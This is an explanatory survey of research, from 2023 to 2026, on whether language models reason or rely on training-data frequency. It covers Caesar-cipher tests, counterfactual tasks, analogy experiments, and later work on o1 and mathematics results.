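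To test the effect of task probability, the researchers counted mentions of each shift in C4, a large collection of web text. A shift of 13 was by far the most common, because people use it in online forums to hide spoilers. The next most common were 1, the simplest example, and 3, which Julius Caesar used. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% on a shift of 2, which is surely no harder than a shift of 3.

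Frequency does not fully explain the results, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with the more common 13. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from C4. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests it had learned a more general method, although its accuracy still rose sharply at 13. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored near zero on ciphers. That left almost no room for a difference between common and rare shifts, so the statistical comparison covers only the other three models.

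GPT-4's errors on rare shifts also fit the Bayesian argument. With a shift of 10, it once decoded a sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. When a model can make little use of the input, the likelihood is about the same for every candidate, so the output depends mostly on the prior, which favors famous text.

The researchers mostly used short, direct prompts, so a model might have done better with more help. When they asked GPT-4 to work step by step, its decoding improved substantially, but common shifts and likely sentences were still easier. They also reply that they claim only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that any are impossible. Using the same kind of prompt in both conditions is enough to support that claim.

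This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the claim hard to refute. McCoy and colleagues count any setting with the predicted difference as support, but do not count a setting where the model gets everything right as evidence against the claim. The experiments therefore show that the effect exists in these models, but not how often it matters in ordinary use.

### Common and rare versions of other tasks

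The researchers made similar comparisons with other tasks. The table gives GPT-4's percent accuracy in the preprint. Pig Latin is a word game in which "main" becomes "ainmay". The researchers invented a rare version in which it becomes "ainmuv".

| Common version | Less common version | Common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin | Translate into the invented version | 39 | 13 |
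| Join the first letters of words | Join the second letters | 76 | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80 | 32 |

The common formula in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so pairs of numbers that illustrate it appear on many web pages. The rare formula has no special use. For an input of 328, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 with the common formula but answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 with the rare one. Since the two formulas give different answers for the same input, the common formula's answers might have been more likely as text. The researchers therefore ran another version with inputs chosen so that both formulas had the same answers. GPT-4 scored 44% on the common formula and still 0% on the rare one.

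Sorting provides a control. The phrase "in alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common in C4 as "in reverse alphabetical order", but "in descending order" is only about 1.5 times as common as "in ascending order". GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally accurately in both directions, 82% ascending and 80% descending, so reversing an order is not always hard for it.

Reverse alphabetical order may be harder for people too, since they learn the alphabet forwards. The HANS paper included human scores, but McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the *Embers* tasks. They expect people to be less sensitive to frequency, because people can apply an explicit rule, but they acknowledge they cannot make strong claims about the difference without a fair comparison.

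Output probability affected how well the models counted. The researchers gave the models lists of up to 100 words and asked how many words there were. Accuracy often rose at multiples of 10, which are the most frequent numbers in ordinary text. GPT-4's accuracy had an absolute correlation of 0.84 with the frequency of the correct number and 0.70 with its size. Frequency was the better predictor for every model except Llama 3. Because size and frequency are related, the researchers also compared common numbers with the two numbers on either side of each. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better when the answer was the common number.

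Input probability had a weaker effect, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with a shift of 13, it got 21% of the likely sentences right and 11% of the shuffled ones. The effect was small or absent on most of the other tasks, but it was large when GPT-4 was asked for a public figure's birthday. GPT-4 scored 99% for the people mentioned most often online and 23% for those mentioned least. The researchers had expected this because a model cannot work out a birthday from a name and must have seen it in training.

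McCoy and his colleagues found further evidence that accuracy depends more on the output than on the input. They tested GPT-4 on a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 scored 51% when the answer was ordinary English and only 21% when it was encoded text.

None of these experiments isolates autoregression as the cause. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on common tasks. Separating these explanations would require comparable models trained in other ways. The results do support the broader point that knowing how a model was trained can help predict its mistakes.

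### Wu and colleagues' counterfactual tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) published a very similar test in *Reasoning or Reciting?* two months before the *Embers* preprint. They took tasks that language models did well and changed one assumption in each, so that the usual answer no longer applied. They call the altered versions counterfactual tasks. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well on the altered version as on the original.

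In one test, Wu and colleagues asked models what a short computer program would print. Python, a common programming language, numbers the positions in a list from 0, so position 4 in "qrstu" is "u". They invented ThonPy, which is the same except that it numbers positions from 1, so position 4 is "t". They tested the models on 113 cases in which the two languages give different outputs.

A model might fail such a test because it misunderstood or ignored the new rule. To check for this, the researchers added simpler questions that depend on the same rule, such as finding one letter in "qrstu". The table gives some of GPT-4's scores, in percent, when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. The last column gives its scores on these simpler questions under the altered rule.

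| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Usual | Altered | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what a program prints | Number positions from 0 | Number them from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Judge whether chess openings are legal | Normal starting positions | Knights and bishops change places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | Premises fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

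Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4's result is worse than it looks. GPT-4 could identify where the pieces started but could hardly use that information. The programming result is less clear. A model that finds each position correctly 91% of the time, with independent errors, would get through a program with ten such steps only 39% of the time. Small errors could therefore account for part of the gap, even if GPT-4 was applying the right rule.

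The logic scores may be too high for a different reason. Wu and colleagues made premises false by replacing words, for instance "dogs" with "headphones". A model could reverse the replacement and solve the original problem, which may have been in its training data.

Addition shows the effect of frequency most clearly. In base 9, each column carries at nine, so 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use. It scored 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, which are closer to base 10 but less common.

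Worked examples in the prompt helped a lot. With two examples, GPT-4 reached 99.1% in base 8 but 67.0% in base 9. With 16, it reached 88.4% in base 9, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that better prompts are unlikely to close the gap completely. But examples did close it in base 8, so some of the poor scores without examples were due to how the researchers wrote the prompts.

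Wu and colleagues also consider the objection that their results are trivial, since any model should do best on what it has seen most. They reply that a good learner would acquire the general idea of addition and apply it in any base. They did not test people, but they suggest that people might also do worse on unfamiliar versions when short of time, and could adapt given enough time to think.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" (2023) found that GPT-4 did better than chance on most tasks under the altered rules, and that models that did well on the usual version of a task tended to do well on the altered one. The paper does not conclude that models only recite. Ordinary test scores are therefore still some evidence of general ability.

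McCoy and colleagues describe Wu and colleagues' work as contemporaneous with theirs and as a special case of a more general effect. A counterfactual task departs from a usual version, but tasks can also be more or less probable when no usual version exists. For example, there is no standard formula for multiplying and adding, but some formulas are more common than others. McCoy and colleagues also measured frequency in collections of text, which Wu and colleagues did not do.

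*Embers* therefore did not originate the method of altering familiar tasks. Wu and colleagues do not cite HANS, and there is no evidence that it inspired them. *Embers* and Wu and colleagues both cite a 2022 result by Razeghi and colleagues, who showed that language models do better at arithmetic with numbers that are common in their training text.

### Designing a fair comparison

A test of this kind requires two versions of a task that are equally difficult but differ in frequency. Equal difficulty is hard to guarantee. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. Naming a note of a tune in an unfamiliar key may require recalling the tune in its usual key and then converting it. The comparison is more convincing when the rare version looks no harder than a common one, as with cipher shifts of 2 and 3.

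The researcher then has to estimate how common each version is. For ciphers, McCoy and colleagues searched C4 for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13", the usual name for a shift of 13, and read the results to remove false matches, including a gene called ROT2. The estimate is rough because it assumes that C4 resembles the model's training text and that the number of pages mentioning a task reflects how many illustrate it. Asking the model how hard a question is can't replace this estimate. In 15 trials where GPT-4 had given a wrong answer, the researchers asked it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time.

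The prompts should differ only in the words that specify the version, and the researcher should include a simple check that the model has understood them. Where possible, the researcher should run the test once with the same inputs for both versions and once with the same correct answers, as McCoy and colleagues did for the two formulas. The questions should be hard enough that the model makes some mistakes, but not so hard that it fails both versions.

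The number of questions limits how small a difference the test can detect. *Embers* used 100 questions per condition for most tasks. If the answers are independent and accuracy is around 50%, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap has to be about 14 points to stand out from chance. Most of the gaps between common and rare tasks that McCoy and colleagues reported for GPT-4 were far larger than that.

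## The debate over whether language models reason, 2023–2026

McCoy and his co-authors designed the *Embers* experiments to find out which tasks are harder for a language model. Other researchers have used the results in a larger dispute over whether such models reason or only reproduce patterns from their training text. But a system can reason and still do better on familiar material. People, for example, reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the correct conclusion, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. A gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot reason. The size of the gap and what makes it shrink are more informative.

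### The test of OpenAI's o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. If the effects in *Embers* come from training on next-word prediction, a model with a good deal of other training might show less of them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran o1 on some of the *Embers* tasks. OpenAI hid the chains of thought but reported the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty.

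With o1, the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. GPT-4 had scored only 3% when asked to join the second letters of a list of words, while o1 scored 99.9%, close to its 100% for first letters. On the other four tasks, o1 was also about as accurate on the rare versions as on the common ones.

Scores that high leave little room for a gap, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting test, every word began with "i", forcing o1 to compare later letters. It sorted words substantially better into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers, o1 handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but did better with the common shift of 13 when the message was less likely.

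Output probability had a much clearer effect. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it showed the same tendency on the three other tasks used for this comparison. It also used more tokens when the answer was improbable. Rare tasks took more tokens than common ones for ciphers and acronyms, but not for the other three pairs of tasks.

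Using more tokens is a milder problem than getting the answer wrong. On the acronyms, o1 evidently had a method that worked for second letters as well as first, and the unfamiliar version only took more tokens. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning reduces a model's sensitivity to probability but may not remove it. They suggest that the sensitivity could arise as o1 writes its chain of thought, which still means generating likely text, or as it chooses between possible chains. They could not test either idea because the chains were hidden.

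### Three influences on chain-of-thought answers

Researchers can see the chain of thought when they ask an ordinary model to write one. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) did this with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, a few months before the o1 study. The models decoded seven-letter words, some common and some nonsense such as "xcbrouw", at all 25 cipher shifts, writing one letter per step.

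The researchers predicted how a model would perform under different ways of solving the problem. A model that applied the rule perfectly would always be right, one that had memorized the task would do best at the common shift of 13, and one that relied on output probability would do better on real words than on nonsense.

A fourth possibility, which they call noisy reasoning, is that the model follows the rule but sometimes slips. It can undo a shift of n by moving each letter back n places or forward 26 − n places, so the shorter route takes min(n, 26 − n) moves. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each move has a 1% chance of going wrong. The chance of decoding a seven-letter word correctly is then

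0.99^(7 × min(n, 26 − n)),

which is 93% for a shift of 1, 43% for a shift of 12 and 93% again for a shift of 25.

GPT-4's results combined the last three patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, then recovered between 20 and 25, as expected with noisy reasoning. It jumped at 13, even though 13 requires the most moves of any shift. Accuracy was also much higher for common words. In a regression, the number of moves, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer each had a separate effect.

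The next table compares the letters that GPT-4 wrote in its steps with the word it finally gave. Each row covers 100 words.

| Words | Shift | Steps and answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Common | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Nonsense | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Nonsense | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

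With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 70 of the common words right, but in 55 of those cases its steps contained a mistake. It had apparently corrected the result to a plausible word, as a reader might change "staz" to "stay". The same tendency lowered its accuracy on nonsense words, where it sometimes changed a correct string of letters.

Writing out the steps still mattered. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell back to about its level without a chain of thought. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect at an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic the cipher requires.

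Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models' performance reflects both memorization and "a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning", a middle position that they say adds nuance to *Embers*. They studied only one task, chosen because it separates difficulty from frequency unusually well, so the balance between the three influences may differ on other tasks. But the study shows that McCoy himself does not take the *Embers* results to mean that language models cannot reason.

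### The dispute over analogies

The longest exchange concerns analogies. In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem, without any examples to learn from. In one kind, the solver sees "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

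Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might be reciting training data, and tested it on problems with a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tested altered alphabets more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each problem. People averaged 75% across all the alphabets, including the normal one, and did about as well on the altered ones as on the normal one. GPT-3 averaged 49% and GPT-4 45%, and both did worse as the alphabet became less familiar. However, GPT-4 was almost always right when asked only which letter came before or after another in the new order.

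Lewis and Mitchell cite *Embers* as one of four papers showing that models do worse on versions of a task that are rare in their training data. *Embers* supports that statement, but it gives less support to their conclusion that GPT models lack the abstract reasoning needed for humanlike intelligence. That conclusion rests on their own comparison of the models with people. They credit their method to Wu and colleagues, so they use McCoy's findings as background rather than basing their test on his.

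#### The counting explanation

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They argued that a model must convert letters into positions to see how a letter has changed, that this conversion requires counting, and that language models count badly. They do not cite McCoy here, but *Embers* supports the last claim, since GPT-4's accuracy at counting words depended on how common the correct number was.

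They tested the explanation by letting GPT-4 write and run code. In one problem, "q a h v" became "q a h m". GPT-4 wrote a program to look up the letters in the shuffled alphabet, found that the last one had moved two places, and applied the same move to "k w b f" to get the correct answer, "k w b t". Nobody had told it to use code or said that the letters' positions mattered.

With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. In the version that Webb and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code, and a system with the code tool scored 22.5% when told not to use it. The improvement therefore came from running code, not from another difference between the two systems. A chain of thought alone helped less. GPT-4 correctly identified the interval between two nearby letters in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

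The comparison with people used few problems, however, and GPT-4's accuracy varied widely by problem type. According to the error counts in the preprint, GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 problems. It solved 64 of the 80 that involved extending a sequence, moving a letter or removing a repeated one, but only 6 of the 40 that involved sorting letters or replacing one that was out of place. Many of those errors followed a rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the whole string. People often make errors of this kind too.

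Webb and colleagues address the possible objection that the code merely turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers. They argue that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 chose the restatement itself. They limit their conclusion to analogies and accept that in other areas, such as logic, models may depend more on retrieving similar examples.

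#### Lewis and Mitchell's rejoinder

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, deny that the problems require counting. A solver needs to know only which letter follows another, not that a letter is sixth in the alphabet. GPT-4 could name the next letter when asked directly. Both sides' measurements can be right, because naming the next letter on request is easier than noticing from an example that one letter follows another. The two sides disagree about whether noticing this is part of making the analogy or a separate skill that the analogy requires.

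The rejoinder also has new experiments, one of which avoids the counting problem. Webb and colleagues had used grids of digits in which the solver works out the pattern and fills in the missing entry, always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to other places, and separately replaced the digits with symbols. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
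|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

GPT-4 beat people on the original grids but fell far behind them when the blank moved, although it correctly located the blank in all nine trial grids. The symbols hardly affected its performance. These results are the best evidence for Lewis and Mitchell's view, but they suggest a narrower fault than a general inability to handle unfamiliar material. In the original format, the answer is also the next piece of text, which is what these models learned to predict. When the blank is in the middle of the grid, the answer no longer comes next. That could explain the drop in performance and would fit McCoy's approach of tracing models' faults to their training task, but Lewis and Mitchell did not test this explanation.

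Their other results are less decisive. On letter problems that required an extra step, such as carrying the rule over from letters to numbers, people averaged only 36% and GPT-4 27%. In a test with stories, GPT-4 chose the better analogy 18 out of 18 times when that analogy came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second, while people did equally well in either order. Rewording the stories lowered both GPT-4's score and people's, but 18 stories are too few to tell whether GPT-4's fell more.

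Lewis and Mitchell tested only simple prompts, without a chain of thought, and left reasoning models for later work. When the paper appeared in a journal as *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), its title named only the GPT family. Others have described the results less carefully. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) summarizes the altered-alphabet results by stating that "language models perform significantly worse when exposed to even small variations". Bowman had warned against citing old failures in this way.

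Newer models do well on at least some analogies. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports scores of 83% to 91% on analogical reasoning for a group of models that includes DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. That test did not pair familiar problems with altered ones, so it cannot settle the dispute. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which Webb co-wrote, instead examines models' internal mechanisms. It concludes that their reasoning depends on symbolic mechanisms, which developed during training without anyone building them in.

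### Ciphers as evidence of memorization

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) draw a more sceptical conclusion from McCoy's work than he does. They wanted a test that a model could not pass by having seen the questions in training, and chose ciphers because anyone can generate endless new questions. Citing *Embers* for the effects of task and output probability, they used four shifts and both real and nonsense words. They attribute GPT-4o's success with a shift of 3 to contamination, and suggest that the model had memorized the encoded forms of particular words.

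*Embers* supports their choice of test and predicts that a shift of 3 and real words will be easier. It does not show that memorized words are the reason, and GPT-4o's scores on the most open-ended prompt, with no worked examples, give some grounds for doubt.

| Task | Words | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Real | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| Decoding | Nonsense | 28 | 40 | 32 |
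| Encoding | Real | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoding | Nonsense | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The encoding scores fit the memorization account well. GPT-4o encoded most real words with the famous shift and almost nothing otherwise. In the decoding task, though, it wrote out the letters one at a time before answering, and it decoded 80% of real words at a shift of 6, even though words encoded that way are unlikely to be common in its training data. It decoded nonsense no better at a shift of 3 than at 6 or 9. In GPT-4, Prabhakar and colleagues described noisy reasoning biased toward likely words, which would explain the decoding results better than memorization. Each score covers only about 25 words, so differences of about ten points mean little.

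Musawi and Lu collected these results from GPT-4o at the end of 2024, when o1 already decoded more than 90% of the most likely messages in McCoy's test. The results are better evidence about the models Musawi and Lu tested than about language models in general.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. Every model preferred some shifts to others, even though random strings give no evidence for any shift. Cheng and colleagues cite McCoy's cipher work as a motivation and directly extend it. The preferences differed from model to model, so a single count of web pages may not reliably predict any one model's bias.

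### Mathematics in 2026

None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026. The best evidence on what those models can do comes from mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science of AI reasoning as far from settled, but notes that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt in May. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse", published on LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, a period when AI produced many mathematical results.

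These results rule out the claim that language models only repeat their training text, because that text could not have contained the proof of a theorem nobody had proved. A defender of the claim could still argue that the models retrieve known techniques and recombine them, and call this "approximate retrieval", a phrase that Lewis and Mitchell take from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. But human mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques, and if retrieval includes finding a new combination that solves an open problem, it is no longer an alternative to reasoning.

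The mathematical results don't test the claim in *Embers* that models do worse on rare problems than on equally complex common ones. A test would need matched pairs of such problems, and open problems do not come in such pairs. The count also covers the problems that mathematicians mention most, which tend to have a large literature around them. A model could solve many of these and still do worse, or need more computation, on an equally hard problem in a neglected field.

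Tools complicate the comparison further, because a model that writes a short program can decode a shift of 12 as reliably as a shift of 13 if the program is correct. McCoy and colleagues suggested in the o1 paper that running Python code might overcome the limitations they had found. A test of late-2026 models would therefore have to report results with and without such tools separately.

### McCoy's own position

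McCoy's recent statements mostly compare how AI systems perform in high- and low-probability settings. The o1 paper describes "an impressive advance" but also reports that probability still affects the model's performance. In *Understanding the abilities of AI systems*, an undated poster, McCoy and Zhou write that many popular AI systems do better in high-probability settings "even when there is no difference in complexity". They do not say whether the systems truly reason.

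The poster does use the present tense, but all its results come from the older models in *Embers*.
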